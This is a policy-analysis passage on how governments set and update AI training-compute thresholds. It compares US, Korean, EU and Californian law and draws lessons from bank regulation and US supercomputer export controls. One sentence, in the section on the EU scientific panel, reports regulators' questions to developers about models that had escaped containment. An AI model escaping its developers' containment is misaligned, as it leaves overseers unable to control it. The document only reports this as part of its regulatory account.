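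### An agency's proposal and a vote for Congress

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, would require developers of systems above 10^26 operations to join a Department of Energy testing program and bar them from deploying those systems if they don't. Fines would start at $1 million a day. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition by rule, but it would take effect only after Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it.

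A joint resolution has to pass both houses and then go to the president, like a law. Ending debate in the Senate normally takes 60 of 100 votes, and the bill sets no deadline or special procedure for the vote. The old number stays unless Congress acts, whereas in the EU a new number takes effect if Parliament and the Council do nothing. Congress can already amend its own laws at any time, so the Secretary's power adds little beyond an official draft. That draft could still help, because a busy committee is more likely to take up a number that an agency has already worked out and defended.

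Congress can't copy the European arrangement because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that one house can't cancel an executive decision on its own. Congress can reserve the right to disapprove a rule by joint resolution, but the president can veto that resolution, and the rule will usually have come from the president's own administration. Congress therefore has to choose between requiring a vote to approve each change, which makes change difficult, and relying on a vote to disapprove it, which makes change difficult to stop. It could make approval easier by guaranteeing an up-or-down vote within, say, 60 days. Congress has guaranteed such votes for trade agreements.

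The Secretary would not have to propose anything, but the bill requires a yearly plan for federal oversight, including ways to cope with improving algorithmic efficiency. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. In June 2026 the bill was still in the Senate Commerce Committee, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025).

### South Korea's decree

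South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, imposes safety duties on operators of AI systems whose cumulative training compute reaches a level set by presidential decree. The Act contains no number and no guidance on choosing one. The decree sets the level at 10^26, and a system must also meet criteria published by the Minister of Science and ICT that take account of its risk and the state of technology. The minister can therefore narrow or widen coverage above 10^26 without amending the decree.

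To change the compute threshold in South Korea, the ministry drafts an amendment to the decree and normally publishes it for at least 40 days of comment. The government's legislation office reviews the text, the cabinet deliberates and the president signs. The National Assembly doesn't vote on the amendment. One of its committees can object that a decree goes beyond the Act, but the Assembly would have to pass a new law to overturn the threshold.

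South Korea's science ministry opened comments on the first decree on 12 November 2025, and the decree came into force 71 days later. At that pace, a new threshold would take less time than the European Parliament and the Council have to object to a European one. Because a statute grants the power, a new president can change the number but can't abolish the whole arrangement, as a new US president did by revoking Executive Order 14110. As with the European power, however, nobody has to review the number by a set date.

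### Should the legislature keep the number?

Part of the case for keeping the threshold in statute is democratic. A threshold determines which companies bear costs and how much risk the public accepts from the rest, and science alone can't settle that. Voters can more easily hold legislators responsible for a recorded vote than trace a technical amendment by an agency. Setting the number in statute also has a legal advantage, because a company can't then argue that an agency exceeded its authority in choosing it.

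Stability also helps developers, who commit money 5 to 18 months before a training run ends. A bill in the California legislature is public for months before it passes, and companies know when it would take effect. An agency could give as much notice, but only if it chose to or a law required it.

However, a legislature has limited time, and no group has an obvious reason to lobby for updating a compute threshold. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, predicts that SB 53 will need repeated updates and doubts whether the department can convince the legislature to make them. Its reasoning is that algorithmic efficiency doubles about every 16 months, which supports lowering the threshold, while SB 53's own standard supports raising it. Legislators who hear both arguments may find it easiest to leave the threshold unchanged.

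The other danger is that negotiators trade the threshold against provisions such as penalties and audits, so its final level reflects what each side gave up elsewhere. This happened to the power to update the threshold in SB 53, and American bank regulation provides a complete example involving a numerical threshold.

### The $50 billion bank threshold

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress passed the Dodd–Frank Act in July 2010, which required the Federal Reserve, the central bank, to apply stricter standards to bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets. These included tougher capital and liquidity rules, stress tests, and plans for winding the company up if it failed. Congress didn't index the $50 billion threshold. If a council of financial regulators recommended it, the Federal Reserve could raise the threshold for some of the standards, but not for capital, liquidity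 or stress tests. It is not known to have used this power.

In 2014 Daniel Tarullo, the Federal Reserve governor in charge of regulation, suggested that $100 billion might be a better threshold than the Dodd-Frank Act's $50 billion. Barney Frank, one of the act's two main sponsors, also came to think $50 billion was too low, although from 2015 he sat on the board of a bank that stood to gain from a higher threshold. Congress did not raise the general threshold until May 2018, when it passed a law setting it at $250 billion. The Federal Reserve kept the power to apply stricter standards to banks with assets between $100 billion and $250 billion.

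Supporters of the increase argued that regional banks mostly took deposits and made loans, and that the failure of one would not endanger the financial system the way a Wall Street failure might. They said the rules cost these banks money they could have lent, and that a sharp cutoff discouraged banks from growing past it. Opponents, led by Senator Elizabeth Warren, said several mid-sized banks could get into trouble at once. They pointed to Countrywide, a mortgage lender with about $200 billion in assets that had nearly collapsed in the crisis. Frank thought a $250 billion threshold was too high. The Congressional Budget Office expected the law to make the failure of a large bank slightly more likely.

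Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 with about $209 billion in assets, well above the old threshold. In its review, the Federal Reserve mainly blamed the bank's managers, but also its own supervisors and the looser rules it had written after the 2018 law. The higher threshold probably contributed to the failure, but the law still allowed the Federal Reserve to apply stricter rules to a bank of that size, and it had chosen not to.

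This case supports the worry about delay, since four years passed between Tarullo's suggestion and the new law. It also casts doubt on the idea of a visible vote, because neither chamber voted on the $250 billion threshold alone. The Senate voted 67–31 and the House 258–159 for a package that also relaxed mortgage rules, exempted small banks from limits on trading and gave consumers free credit freezes.

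Congress raised the bank threshold fivefold after almost eight years. If it had indexed the original $50 billion to national output, the threshold would have reached only about $69 billion by 2018. Most of the increase was therefore a decision to regulate fewer banks, and the outdated number gave Congress an occasion to make it. A legislature that seldom gets to revise a threshold has reason to make a large change when it does. One case can't establish that as a rule, but legislators would have a much better excuse for a large change to a compute threshold, because frontier compute grows fivefold in only about a year.

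### What a revenue test adds

A revenue test can make an outdated compute threshold less harmful. California, New York and Illinois reserve their heaviest duties for developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates. Smaller companies above the compute threshold have lighter duties, such as basic transparency reports. The revenue test will therefore spare start-ups the full burden as cheaper chips bring them over the compute threshold, even if nobody raises it.

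None of the three laws indexes its $500 million revenue threshold to inflation, but a fixed figure matters much less for revenue than for compute. At 3% inflation, $500 million will be worth about $370 million in today's money after ten years, so the test will gradually cover somewhat smaller companies. California's department must also review the revenue figure every year to keep it aimed at "well-resourced" developers, while New York and Illinois rely on their general reports.

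The cost test in California's SB 1047 would have raised the effective compute threshold without official action. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train, with the dollar figure adjusted for inflation. Based on Heim and Koessler's estimates of rental prices and hardware progress, $100 million would have bought about 1.4 × 10^26 operations in 2024 and would buy about 10^27 in 2030. Since a model had to meet both conditions, the effective threshold would have risen with the amount of compute that sum could buy. The original version of New York's bill would have had a similar effect. California and New York both ended up with a revenue test instead, which depends on the company and doesn't change the compute threshold.

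A revenue test can also cover companies unintentionally. Lawfare's example is Airbnb, which has ample revenue and makes heavy use of Qwen, an open-weight model from China. If Airbnb fine-tunes the model and the state counts the original developer's compute towards the total, Airbnb might qualify as a large frontier developer.

The test also does not help when the compute threshold is too high, because a second condition can only narrow the law's coverage. A small company that trains a dangerous model with 10^25 operations is outside the law on both counts. California's legislators recognized part of this problem in the findings of SB 53, where they wrote that models from smaller companies might come to pose a catastrophic risk and that new legislation might then be necessary (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

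## Should an expert body advise, raise alerts or decide?

Whoever sets a compute threshold relies on specialists for the facts, but laws differ on how much power specialists get. The EU has commissioned advice and created a panel that can raise alerts. Outside experts rarely make the binding decision, and both EU and American law restrict their power to do so.

### The advice the Commission received

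Alexander Erben, Max Negele, Lennart Heim and Jaime Sevilla wrote the fullest technical advice on updating a threshold, in a study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service. It is one of six studies from a pool of 15 outside experts. According to the Joint Research Centre, the pool worked closely with the AI Office between September 2024 and June 2025, and its work also contributed to the Commission's July 2025 guidelines. The study's editors state that it gives the authors' opinion, not the Commission's position.

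To set a threshold, Erben and colleagues weigh which models and risks the law is meant to cover, how many models the regulator can examine, and what the duties cost developers. They recommend raising the EU threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 because they think compute works best for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They say 10^25 covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk.

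Under their framework for later adjustments, the regulator first analyses the market to decide how many models to cover. It then estimates how much training compute will grow before the next review and sets the threshold to allow for that growth. Suppose the regulator wants to cover 15 models, the fifteenth-largest took 10^26 FLOP to train, and the next review is six months away. If the regulator expects training compute to double by then, it would set the threshold at 2 × 10^26 FLOP, which would cover too few models at first and about the right number by the next review. The regulator also has to plan for enough staff to assess all the covered models.

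If evaluations keep finding little risk in models above the threshold, the regulator should raise it. If evaluations find serious risks, the regulator should document them with tests and with monitoring after release. It should lower the threshold only as a last resort, after using other legal tools.

They recommend that the enforcement authority review the threshold twice a year with input from technical experts, considering the number of models covered, recent gains in capability and evidence of better algorithmic efficiency. They also lean tentatively towards continuous assessment by a permanent regulatory office. Permanent staff can build up expertise and stay in contact with developers and foreign regulators, while a committee that meets occasionally sees only snapshots. The drawback of continuous assessment is that developers are less able to predict when the threshold might change.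 The two recommendations are compatible, since a permanent office could follow developments all year and still change the threshold only on fixed dates, except in an emergency.

In this division of work, outside experts supply evidence and the regulator decides, though the regulator would also have to supply some of the evidence. Erben and colleagues ask whether enforcement authorities could pay for ablation studies, in which researchers train a model with and without a technique to measure how much the technique contributes.

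The framework would fail if developers stopped training larger base models and instead improved old ones with post-training that takes little compute, because capabilities would then rise while compute barely changed. Erben and colleagues saw no sign of this when they wrote. They admit that they would probably have made different recommendations a year earlier, which is a good argument for frequent reviews. They estimate four- to fivefold annual growth, so the 10^26 figure needed to be five to seven times higher by December 2026, 14 months after the study came out.

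The Commission has not adopted the recommended number and is not known to have published a reply, and it was not required to do either. Even correct and well-informed advice can have no effect on the threshold if the Commission does not have to respond to it.

### The panel that can raise an alert

The AI Act also created a standing body, the scientific panel of independent experts, which can do more than advise. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the Commission invited applications from 16 June to 14 September 2025 and announced the 60 members on 1 June 2026, two months before the Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models.

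Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), the Commission chooses panel members for their expertise and independence, for renewable two-year terms. It should appoint between one and three nationals of each country in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) if suitable candidates apply, and at least four-fifths of the panel must come from these countries. The European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page lists 60 members, of whom 49 are nationals of these countries, one more than the minimum. The other 11 include Yoshua Bengio and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. The chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an Irish researcher.

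During their term, members may not work for a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare any interest that could reasonably appear to compromise them, including those of close family, and update the declaration if circumstances change. The Commission publishes the declarations with the members' CVs. The ban is stricter about current jobs than past ones. It applies to members personally, so a member whose employer tests models for a developer must declare the connection but doesn't clearly have to leave.

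The panel can issue an alert if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for a systemic-risk model.

1. Members prepare an alert, on their own initiative if they wish, with the provider's contact details, the relevant facts and their reasons.
2. A simple majority of all members approves it. With 60 members that takes 31 votes, however many take part.
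3. The AI Office has two weeks from receiving the complete alert to decide whether to act. It can ask for more information, in which case the two weeks start only when it has the answer.
4. If it decides to act, it informs the AI Board of the member states. The Commission can then demand documents, evaluate the model or request changes, and can designate it as a systemic-risk model. Otherwise the AI Office closes the alert.

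The panel can therefore force the AI Office to make a decision, but not a particular one. The regulation doesn't expressly require the AI Office to give reasons for closing an alert. It does require reasons when the AI Office refuses a request for information from a provider, which a panel member working on a task can make with the support of at least a third of the panel. Requiring reasons in both cases would be a small change that would make alerts harder to ignore.

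Alerts also can't release a model from the systemic-risk duties, only bring one under them. If the panel agreed with Erben and colleagues that the threshold is too low, it would have to publish an opinion in favor of a higher one. Its remit seems broad enough for that, since it includes advice on classifying systemic-risk models, and members may start work on their own initiative. However, the Commission pays them only for tasks the AI Office requests, which gives the regulator some influence over what the panel studies.

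As of early December 2026, no alert and no panel opinion on the compute threshold is publicly known. The absence of a public alert is only weak evidence that none exists, because the duty to publish doesn't mention alerts by name. It covers "opinions or recommendations", with exceptions for confidential material. But the Commission's reporting suggests that the panel has been working on other topics. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* says that the panel contributed questions that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped containment. On 23 November, the panel discussed the scope of its first work, on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. The announcement doesn't mention the threshold, although members could propose further topics.

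The Commission doesn't need an alert to start an inquiry. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the Commission's first formal requests for information to 29 August 2026, four weeks after its enforcement powers began. Alerts will matter most when the Commission has missed a model or would rather not investigate it, and neither is known to have happened yet.

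### Why outside experts rarely set a binding number

The main obstacle in EU law is the Meroni doctrine, named after an Italian steel company. In the 1950s, the executive of the European Coal and Steel Community let two private-law bodies run a fund that kept imported scrap metal cheap. Steelmakers had to pay into it, and Meroni challenged its bill. In 1958 the Court of Justice ruled for the company. The Court held that an institution may hand clearly defined executive tasks to an outside body and supervise how it carries them out, but may not hand over broad discretion that amounts to making economic policy.

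The Court has since applied the doctrine more flexibly to EU agencies. In 2014 it upheld the European Securities and Markets Authority's emergency power to ban short selling, a way of betting that a price will fall. The law specified when the agency could act and whom it had to consult, and each ban expired within three months unless the agency renewed it. The Court considered this discretion narrow enough for judges to review.

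An expert body could therefore probably work out how much compute the fifteenth-largest model took, and the law could use that figure as the threshold. Giving it the power to decide at what level AI becomes a systemic risk would be much harder to defend, because that means weighing safety against cost for a whole industry. The scientific panel can't take over the existing power in any case, because only the Commission can adopt delegated acts under the EU treaties. To let the panel set the threshold, legislators would have to take the number out of the Act and create a new procedure for setting it.

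American law has a similar rule, the non-delegation doctrine, which says that Congress can't give away its power to legislate. Congress may let an agency set a threshold if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide the choice. The test is lenient, and the Supreme Court has struck down statutes for failing it in only two cases, both in 1935. The Court is stricter about private bodies. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), it rejected a law that let the larger coal producers and the miners' representatives together set wages and hours for the rest of the industry.

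Two Supreme Court decisions of 27 June 2025 show how much power expert bodies can have. One of them, *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, concerned a fund that subsidizes telephone and internet service. Every quarter, a private non-profit company estimates how much money the fund needs, and the Federal Communications Commission uses the estimate to calculate what carriers must pay. If the agency does nothing for 14 days, the figures count as approved. The Court accepted this because the agency remains in charge and can change the figures. Similarly, a technical body could calculate a compute threshold that would take effect unless an agency stopped it within two weeks.

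Expert decisions come closer to being binding at the US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel of 16 volunteer specialists who grade medical services such as cancer screening. When the panel gives a service one of its two highest grades, most private insurers must cover it at no cost to the patient. In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management*, the Supreme Court found this arrangement constitutional, but only because the health secretary can dismiss the members at will and block their recommendations before they take effect. Less than two weeks later, the secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., postponed a meeting of the task force. American law thus lets experts make binding decisions as long as a political appointee can overrule them, which makes their independence depend on whether that official chooses to interfere.

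### Follow the advice or explain

One option falls between advice that officials can ignore and a decision they can't change. The experts publicly recommend a threshold, and the government either adopts it or publishes its reasons for choosing another. Officials who answer to voters still make the decision, which avoids most of the constitutional problems.

Britain has used this arrangement for its climate targets since the Climate Change Act of 2008. The Act's goal for 2050 was originally an 80% cut in greenhouse gas emissions from 1990 levels, and since 2019 it has been a 100% cut, net of removals. To meet it, ministers set carbon budgets, each of which limits the country's total emissions over five years. The Climate Change Committee, a statutory body with a chair and five to eight other members, must recommend the level of each budget. Ministers must take the recommendation into account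 and publish their reasons if they choose a different level. Both houses of Parliament then vote on the budget. The Committee also reports on progress every year, and the government must respond.

Ministers set six budgets between 2009 and 2021, and none was looser than the Committee had recommended. The government's figure for the fifth, 1,725 million tonnes, differs from the Committee's 1,765 million only because one total includes international shipping and the other does not. The cabinet disagreed over the fourth in 2011, and ministers adopted the recommended level on condition that they would review it in 2014. They left it unchanged after the review.

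Governments have been less willing to follow the Committee's advice on matters that attract less attention. In 2011, ministers kept open the option of using international carbon credits to meet the fourth budget, although the Committee wanted domestic cuts to meet it. In 2019, they carried part of an unused surplus forward to the next budget period against the Committee's advice. The duty to explain seems to work best for a single prominent number, such as a compute threshold.

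However, the British record probably makes the method look stronger than it is. Ministers set a carbon budget about 12 years before it begins, so most of the burden of accepting the advice falls on their successors. A new compute threshold would affect companies within months, and they would complain to the officials who had just approved it. The Committee can also work backwards from a goal fixed by law. The AI Act sets no comparable goal for its threshold, so an expert body would have to choose one before it could recommend anything.

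EU financial law already uses a version of this method. The securities authority drafts detailed technical rules and sends them to the Commission, which normally has three months to decide whether to adopt them. If the Commission wants changes, it must return the draft with an explanation, and the authority has six weeks to revise it. The Commission then makes the final decision. Legislators could give the scientific panel a similar right to propose a compute threshold. Even without an amendment to the Act, the Commission could promise to respond publicly to any panel opinion on the threshold within perhaps two months. This would be a small commitment, and Erben and colleagues' recommendation of 10^26 would be an obvious place to start.

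California's Department of Technology will also have to recommend changes every year, but the legislature doesn't have to respond. Requiring the legislature to hold a vote or publish reasons would bring the state closer to the British arrangement.

### Are the experts neutral?

There are good reasons to doubt that an expert body would take the threshold out of politics, though that prospect is part of its appeal. One is that few people know the subject well. Heim co-wrote three of the main works on compute thresholds, and José Hernández-Orallo, who led the Joint Research Centre's earlier internal report on general-purpose models, now sits on the scientific panel.

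Several panel members also have or have had connections to developers. Most of the 60 work in academia, according to the Commission, but Brundage and Jacob Hilton used to work for OpenAI, and Karl Tuyls for Google DeepMind. Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, which has tested unreleased models for OpenAI and Anthropic. Sevilla, who co-wrote the Joint Research Centre study, co-founded Epoch AI, the main public source of compute estimates. OpenAI paid for Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, and Epoch AI disclosed this about six weeks after publishing the benchmark in 2024.

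None of this shows that anyone's advice is biased. A panel probably couldn't avoid such connections altogether, because people who have never worked with a frontier developer often don't know how large training runs are planned or what they cost. It is also unclear which way any bias would run, since former employees can be unusually critical of the companies they left, and a panel chosen to assess systemic risks will tend to attract people who worry about them.

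Even experts with no ties to developers depend on them for evidence. Erben and colleagues say that much of their guidance comes from limited data and informal conversations with employees of AI companies. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in the autumn of 2026, three civil-society groups urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify providers' claims about their compute use and test results. Without that capacity, even a formally independent panel still relies on figures from the companies it assesses.

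Independence from the regulator also matters, but the rules for the scientific panel address it less. The Commission picks the members, appoints the chair on the panel's recommendation and assigns people to most tasks, while the AI Office and the Joint Research Centre run the secretariat. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* names Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor who is also on the panel, as Lead Scientific Adviser. Such overlap helps the regulator and the panel work together, but it could be awkward if the panel wanted to criticize the Commission for leaving the threshold at 10^25.

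A more basic problem is that the right threshold depends on choices that expertise cannot settle. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that ideas of risk always reflect the assumptions of the people who define it, and that the AI Act uses "systemic risk" to stand in for uncertainty about what AI models might do. Even readers who reject the general theory can see that two specialists who agree on every fact about a model may still disagree about what a compute threshold is for.

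Erben and colleagues write that questions such as which models to cover are hard to answer on purely scientific grounds, and they list the purpose of the threshold among the unresolved challenges. Yet in recommending 10^26, they assume that the threshold should identify the frontier and that an office can examine perhaps 10 to 20 models. If Parliament and the governments paid for twice as many evaluators, the same evidence would support a lower threshold.

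### What can be done about it

Disclosure of members' interests is the easiest remedy, and the EU already requires it. But outsiders can check whether members with connections to developers vote differently from the rest only if they can also see the votes. The implementing regulation requires the panel to publish its opinions but doesn't mention individual votes or dissents. Publishing votes and dissents as well would be more informative than declarations of interest alone, since a 31–29 vote for a threshold of 10^26 should carry much less weight than a unanimous one.

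Publishing the panel's reasoning also lets other researchers check the threshold, which they can't do from the number alone. If the panel states the growth rate it assumes, its estimate of efficiency gains and the number of models it wants to cover, they can change one assumption and see how much the threshold moves. They can also separate factual mistakes from disagreements about policy.

Legislators can best address the political part of the problem by setting the purpose themselves. British monetary policy works in a similar way. Since 1998, the nine members of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee have had statutory power to set the interest rate, while the finance minister sets the inflation target, currently 2%. The committee publishes its minutes and how each member voted. If inflation is more than one percentage point away from the target, the Bank's governor has to write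 a public letter explaining why. Anyone can use official statistics to check whether the experts are meeting the target.

A similar mandate for compute could require the threshold to cover between 10 and 20 of the models released in the past year. Politicians would fund the staff and decide how many models deserve scrutiny, and experts would find the threshold that covers that many. This mandate might also satisfy the Meroni doctrine, because it leaves the experts little room to make policy. It would work less well for a threshold that tracks a fixed capability, because the experts would still have to decide, for example, what counts as serious help with biological weapons.

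A precise mandate also leaves the experts less to decide. Under the 10-to-20 rule, they would mostly estimate how much compute the leading models took to train, which someone would also have to do for a frontier-relative formula.

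## How fast and how predictable has discretionary adjustment been in practice?

Neither the European Commission nor the US Commerce Department is known to have changed a training threshold, so evidence on how officials use such a power has to come from other cases. The longest record comes from US export controls on computers. From the early 1990s to 2006, presidents set the speed above which a company needed a license to export a computer to countries such as China and Russia, and they revised it eight times.

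For most of that time the unit was the MTOPS, one million theoretical operations per second. Manufacturers calculated it from a machine's design, so it measured raw speed rather than performance on any particular task. MTOPS is a rate, like a chip's peak speed, whereas training compute is a total number of operations. A computer running at 190,000 MTOPS, the highest limit any president set in this unit, would need about 17 million years to perform 10^26 operations.

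### Eight changes in twelve years

In January 1996, the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers by the risk they posed. The table shows the limit for civilian buyers in tier 3, which included China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel. For dates before 1996, it shows the general limit. Military buyers in tier 3 had a lower limit until August 2000.

| Date | Old limit (MTOPS) | New limit (MTOPS) | Increase | Months since last change |
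|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 195 (from 1992) | 1,500 | 7.7x | about 24 |
| January 1996 | 1,500 | 7,000 | 4.7x | about 24 |
| July 1999 | 7,000 | 12,300 | 1.8x | 42 |
| February 2000 | 12,300 | 20,000 | 1.6x | 7 |
| August 2000 | 20,000 | 28,000 | 1.4x | 6 |
| January 2001 | 28,000 | 85,000 | 3.0x | 5 |
| January 2002 | 85,000 | 190,000 | 2.2x | 12 |
| February 2006 | 190,000 | 0.75 in a new unit | see below | 49 |

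Most of these figures are from McLoughlin and Fergusson's 2006 Congressional Research Service report, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*. The rest are from official notices and from audits by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which checks the executive branch's work for Congress.

Once a president had decided, the new limit took effect quickly. Clinton announced the 1996 reform 112 days before the rule came out. His January 2001 increase was published as a regulation nine days after he announced it, according to the Commerce Department's *2002 Report on Foreign Policy Export Controls*. Bush announced the 190,000 limit on 2 January 2002 and it applied from 3 March, although the Federal Register didn't publish the notice (Bureau of Export Administration, 2002) until 8 March. American export rules don't need a public comment period, whereas a delegated act in the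 EU would probably take six to nine months.

Deciding to change the limit was the slow part. The limit stayed the same for three and a half years, changed five times in the next two and a half, then stayed the same for another four. For about 45% of the months between January 1996 and February 2006, the limit changed within the following year. The size of a change was no easier to predict. In the twelve months from mid-January 2000, the limit rose almost sevenfold, from 12,300 to 85,000.

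The official reasons for each change did little to help predict the next one. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) gave "rapid technological advances in computing capability" as the reason for that month's increase, and the Bureau repeated those words a year later. That reason doesn't explain why the limit tripled after five months in the first case and roughly doubled after twelve in the second. Exporters did at least know the direction, because no president lowered the limit.

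### Did the limit lead the market or follow it?

Between 1992 and January 2002, the limit rose by a factor of 974:

(190,000 / 195)^(1/10) ≈ 2.0 a year

GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) describes a nearly thousandfold increase over the eight years from 1993, or a factor of about 2.4 a year.

Single chips improved more slowly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) equates Intel's 386 chip, which dates from 1985, with about 6 MTOPS. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) lists a Pentium III on sale in October 1999 at 1,710 MTOPS, which implies growth of 1.5x a year. Supercomputers improved faster because their builders also used more chips. The fastest machine on the Top500 list, a public ranking, ran at about 60 billion operations per second in June 1993 and 7.2 trillion in November 2001, a rise of 1.8x a year.

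On average, then, the limit rose somewhat faster than the technology, although it lagged behind for years. In October 1999, single chips from AMD and Motorola already exceeded the 2,000 MTOPS limit still in force for military buyers. A computer with eight Pentium processors ran at 8,983 MTOPS, so selling one to a civilian buyer in China would have required a license under the limit that applied until that July.

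From 1999, officials tried to catch up by basing limits on machines that weren't yet on sale. The July 1999 limit of 12,300 was just above the 12,251 that Intel expected from an eight-processor computer in mid-2000. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) explains that the 28,000 limit was just above the 26,000 expected from a machine due in early 2001. This is the same idea as setting a compute threshold for the size training runs are expected to reach by the next review, and it works only if the forecast is good. Officials based the 190,000 limit on an expected server with 32 Intel Itanium chips, but it turned out that hardly anyone was making one.

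The increase of 2006 is harder to measure because the unit changed. MTOPS included simple operations on short numbers, which cheap chips had become very good at, and this overstated their value for scientific work by as much as a factor of two. The replacement, adjusted peak performance, counts only operations on numbers at least 64 bits long and gives each processor a weight:

APP = sum over all processors of (weight × peak speed in trillions of operations per second)

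The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers, and 0.3 for all others. A limit of 0.75 therefore meant 0.83 trillion operations per second for a computer built from vector processors and 2.5 trillion for one built from other processors.

The old and new limits can be roughly compared using the 32-chip Itanium server that served as the model for 190,000 MTOPS. The first Itanium chip had a peak of about 3.2 billion such operations per second, so the server would have scored about 0.03. For that kind of machine, the new limit was therefore about 24 times the old one, or an increase of 2.2x a year over four years. Counting this increase, the limit roughly doubled every year on average from 1992 to 2006, but the changes came too unevenly for exporters to plan by that trend.

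The metric, MTOPS, went out of date as well as the threshold, and replacing it took longer than raising the threshold. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, a Stanford study for the government had concluded by the end of 1995 that MTOPS was a poor basis for export controls. In 2002 the Commerce Secretary told GAO that replacing it would require a change in the law, yet in 2006 the government replaced it by regulation, after a report to Congress under the existing act. The same regulation also fixed a smaller oversight. A clause on the handling of license applications still contained a limit of 500 MTOPS from the mid-1990s, which officials admitted they had "repeatedly overlooked" while raising the main limit.

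### How Congress slowed the president down

Within two years of the 1996 reform, members of Congress learned that Russian and Chinese nuclear weapons complexes had obtained American supercomputers, the chairman of the Senate's Subcommittee on International Security, Proliferation, and Federal Services said at a 1998 hearing. In one case, exporters had illegally sent 17 computers to a Russian weapons laboratory.

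Congress responded in November 1997 with the defense authorization act for fiscal year 1998. The act required companies to notify the Commerce Department before selling a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country, even if the sale needed no license. If the Department of Commerce, Defense, Energy or State objected within ten days, the company had to apply for a license.

The president could raise this notification level only by sending Congress a report and then waiting 180 days. The report had to cover the availability of such computers from other countries, all their potential military uses, and the effect of those uses on national security. The new level took effect after the 180 days unless Congress passed a law against it.

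The wait did not apply to the licensing limit for civilian buyers, so Clinton could raise that limit to 12,300 MTOPS immediately in July 1999, while the notification level stayed at 2,000 until January 2000. For just over a year, until the notification level passed 10,000 in August 2000, a company selling a 10,000 MTOPS computer to a civilian buyer in China needed no license but still had to notify the government and wait ten days.

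| Notification level (MTOPS) | Announced | In force from |
|---|---|---|
| 6,500 | July 1999 | January 2000 |
| 12,500 | 1 February 2000 | 14 August 2000 |
| 28,000 | August 2000 | 28 February 2001 |
| 85,000 | January 2001 | 20 March 2001 |

The White House announced the replacement for the 12,500 level before that level took effect. The 28,000 level lasted 20 days because Congress had shortened the waiting period to 60 days in October 2000, allowing the next increase to take effect sooner. A Commerce Department page, *White House Announcement of February 3, 2006*, confirms that the 85,000 level took effect only 60 days after the president's report.

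These dates suggest why Congress shortened the period. Officials were setting thresholds for machines they expected within six months, but the law made them wait six months before the thresholds took effect. By then, a threshold set slightly ahead of the market at best matched it. With computing power doubling every year, a 180-day wait allowed growth of about 41% and a 60-day wait about 12%. At fivefold annual growth, frontier training compute would increase by a factor of 2.2 in 180 days and 1.3 in 60 days.

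### Were the increases justified?

GAO audited the increases repeatedly and found fault with the reasoning each time. Its complaints concern the three subjects that the 1998 act required presidents to cover, although the first audit examined a reform that predated the act.

Officials had less evidence of availability than they implied. For the 1996 reform, they had relied on the Stanford study, which concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS could not be controlled because they were for sale everywhere. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found no empirical evidence for that conclusion. Officials also couldn't explain why they had set the limit for military buyers at 2,000 MTOPS. In 1999 GAO noted that nobody had defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable", the terms on which the case depended. Commerce replied that these were matters of judgment.

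The 2002 increase relied on a forecast that proved mostly wrong. The president's report named ten companies that would be selling 32-chip Itanium servers by early that year. GAO contacted all ten in the spring and found that only Unisys was. Some of the others had no plans to make such a machine because there was no software or market for it. The prediction had come from the computer industry, and Commerce hadn't verified it with a formal study of foreign supply. Senior officials said they lacked the resources for one.

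Presidents did no better on military uses. A study for the Defense and Commerce Departments had listed 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. The August 2000 report covered 22 of them. In 2002 GAO calculated that computers at or below the new limit could meet 98% of the Defense Department's military computing needs. Defense officials conceded that they had chosen the limit based on the market and what they thought they could control.

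The reports barely addressed national security. They argued that the armed forces depended on a healthy American computer industry, which needed exports. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) also found the January 2001 tripling of the threshold "not adequately justified". GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) reported that officials could not document how they had chosen 0.75. Under that threshold, 28 of the 29 computers that Commerce had licensed for export with extensive conditions since 2002 would no longer need a license.

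However, GAO was judging the reports against the statute, and a badly argued increase can still be right. In 2002 the State Department accepted many of GAO's criticisms but maintained that nobody could control such computers any longer, because buyers could link many small machines into a cluster. GAO's own evidence partly supports this. By May 1999, engineers had used parts that anyone could buy to build clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS, several times the licensing limit at the time. These clusters were harder to operate than a finished supercomputer, so the limit still had some effect, but probably less than either side's arguments assumed. The Defense Department also had a fair point that a complete list of military uses was impractical, although it never asked Congress to drop the requirement.

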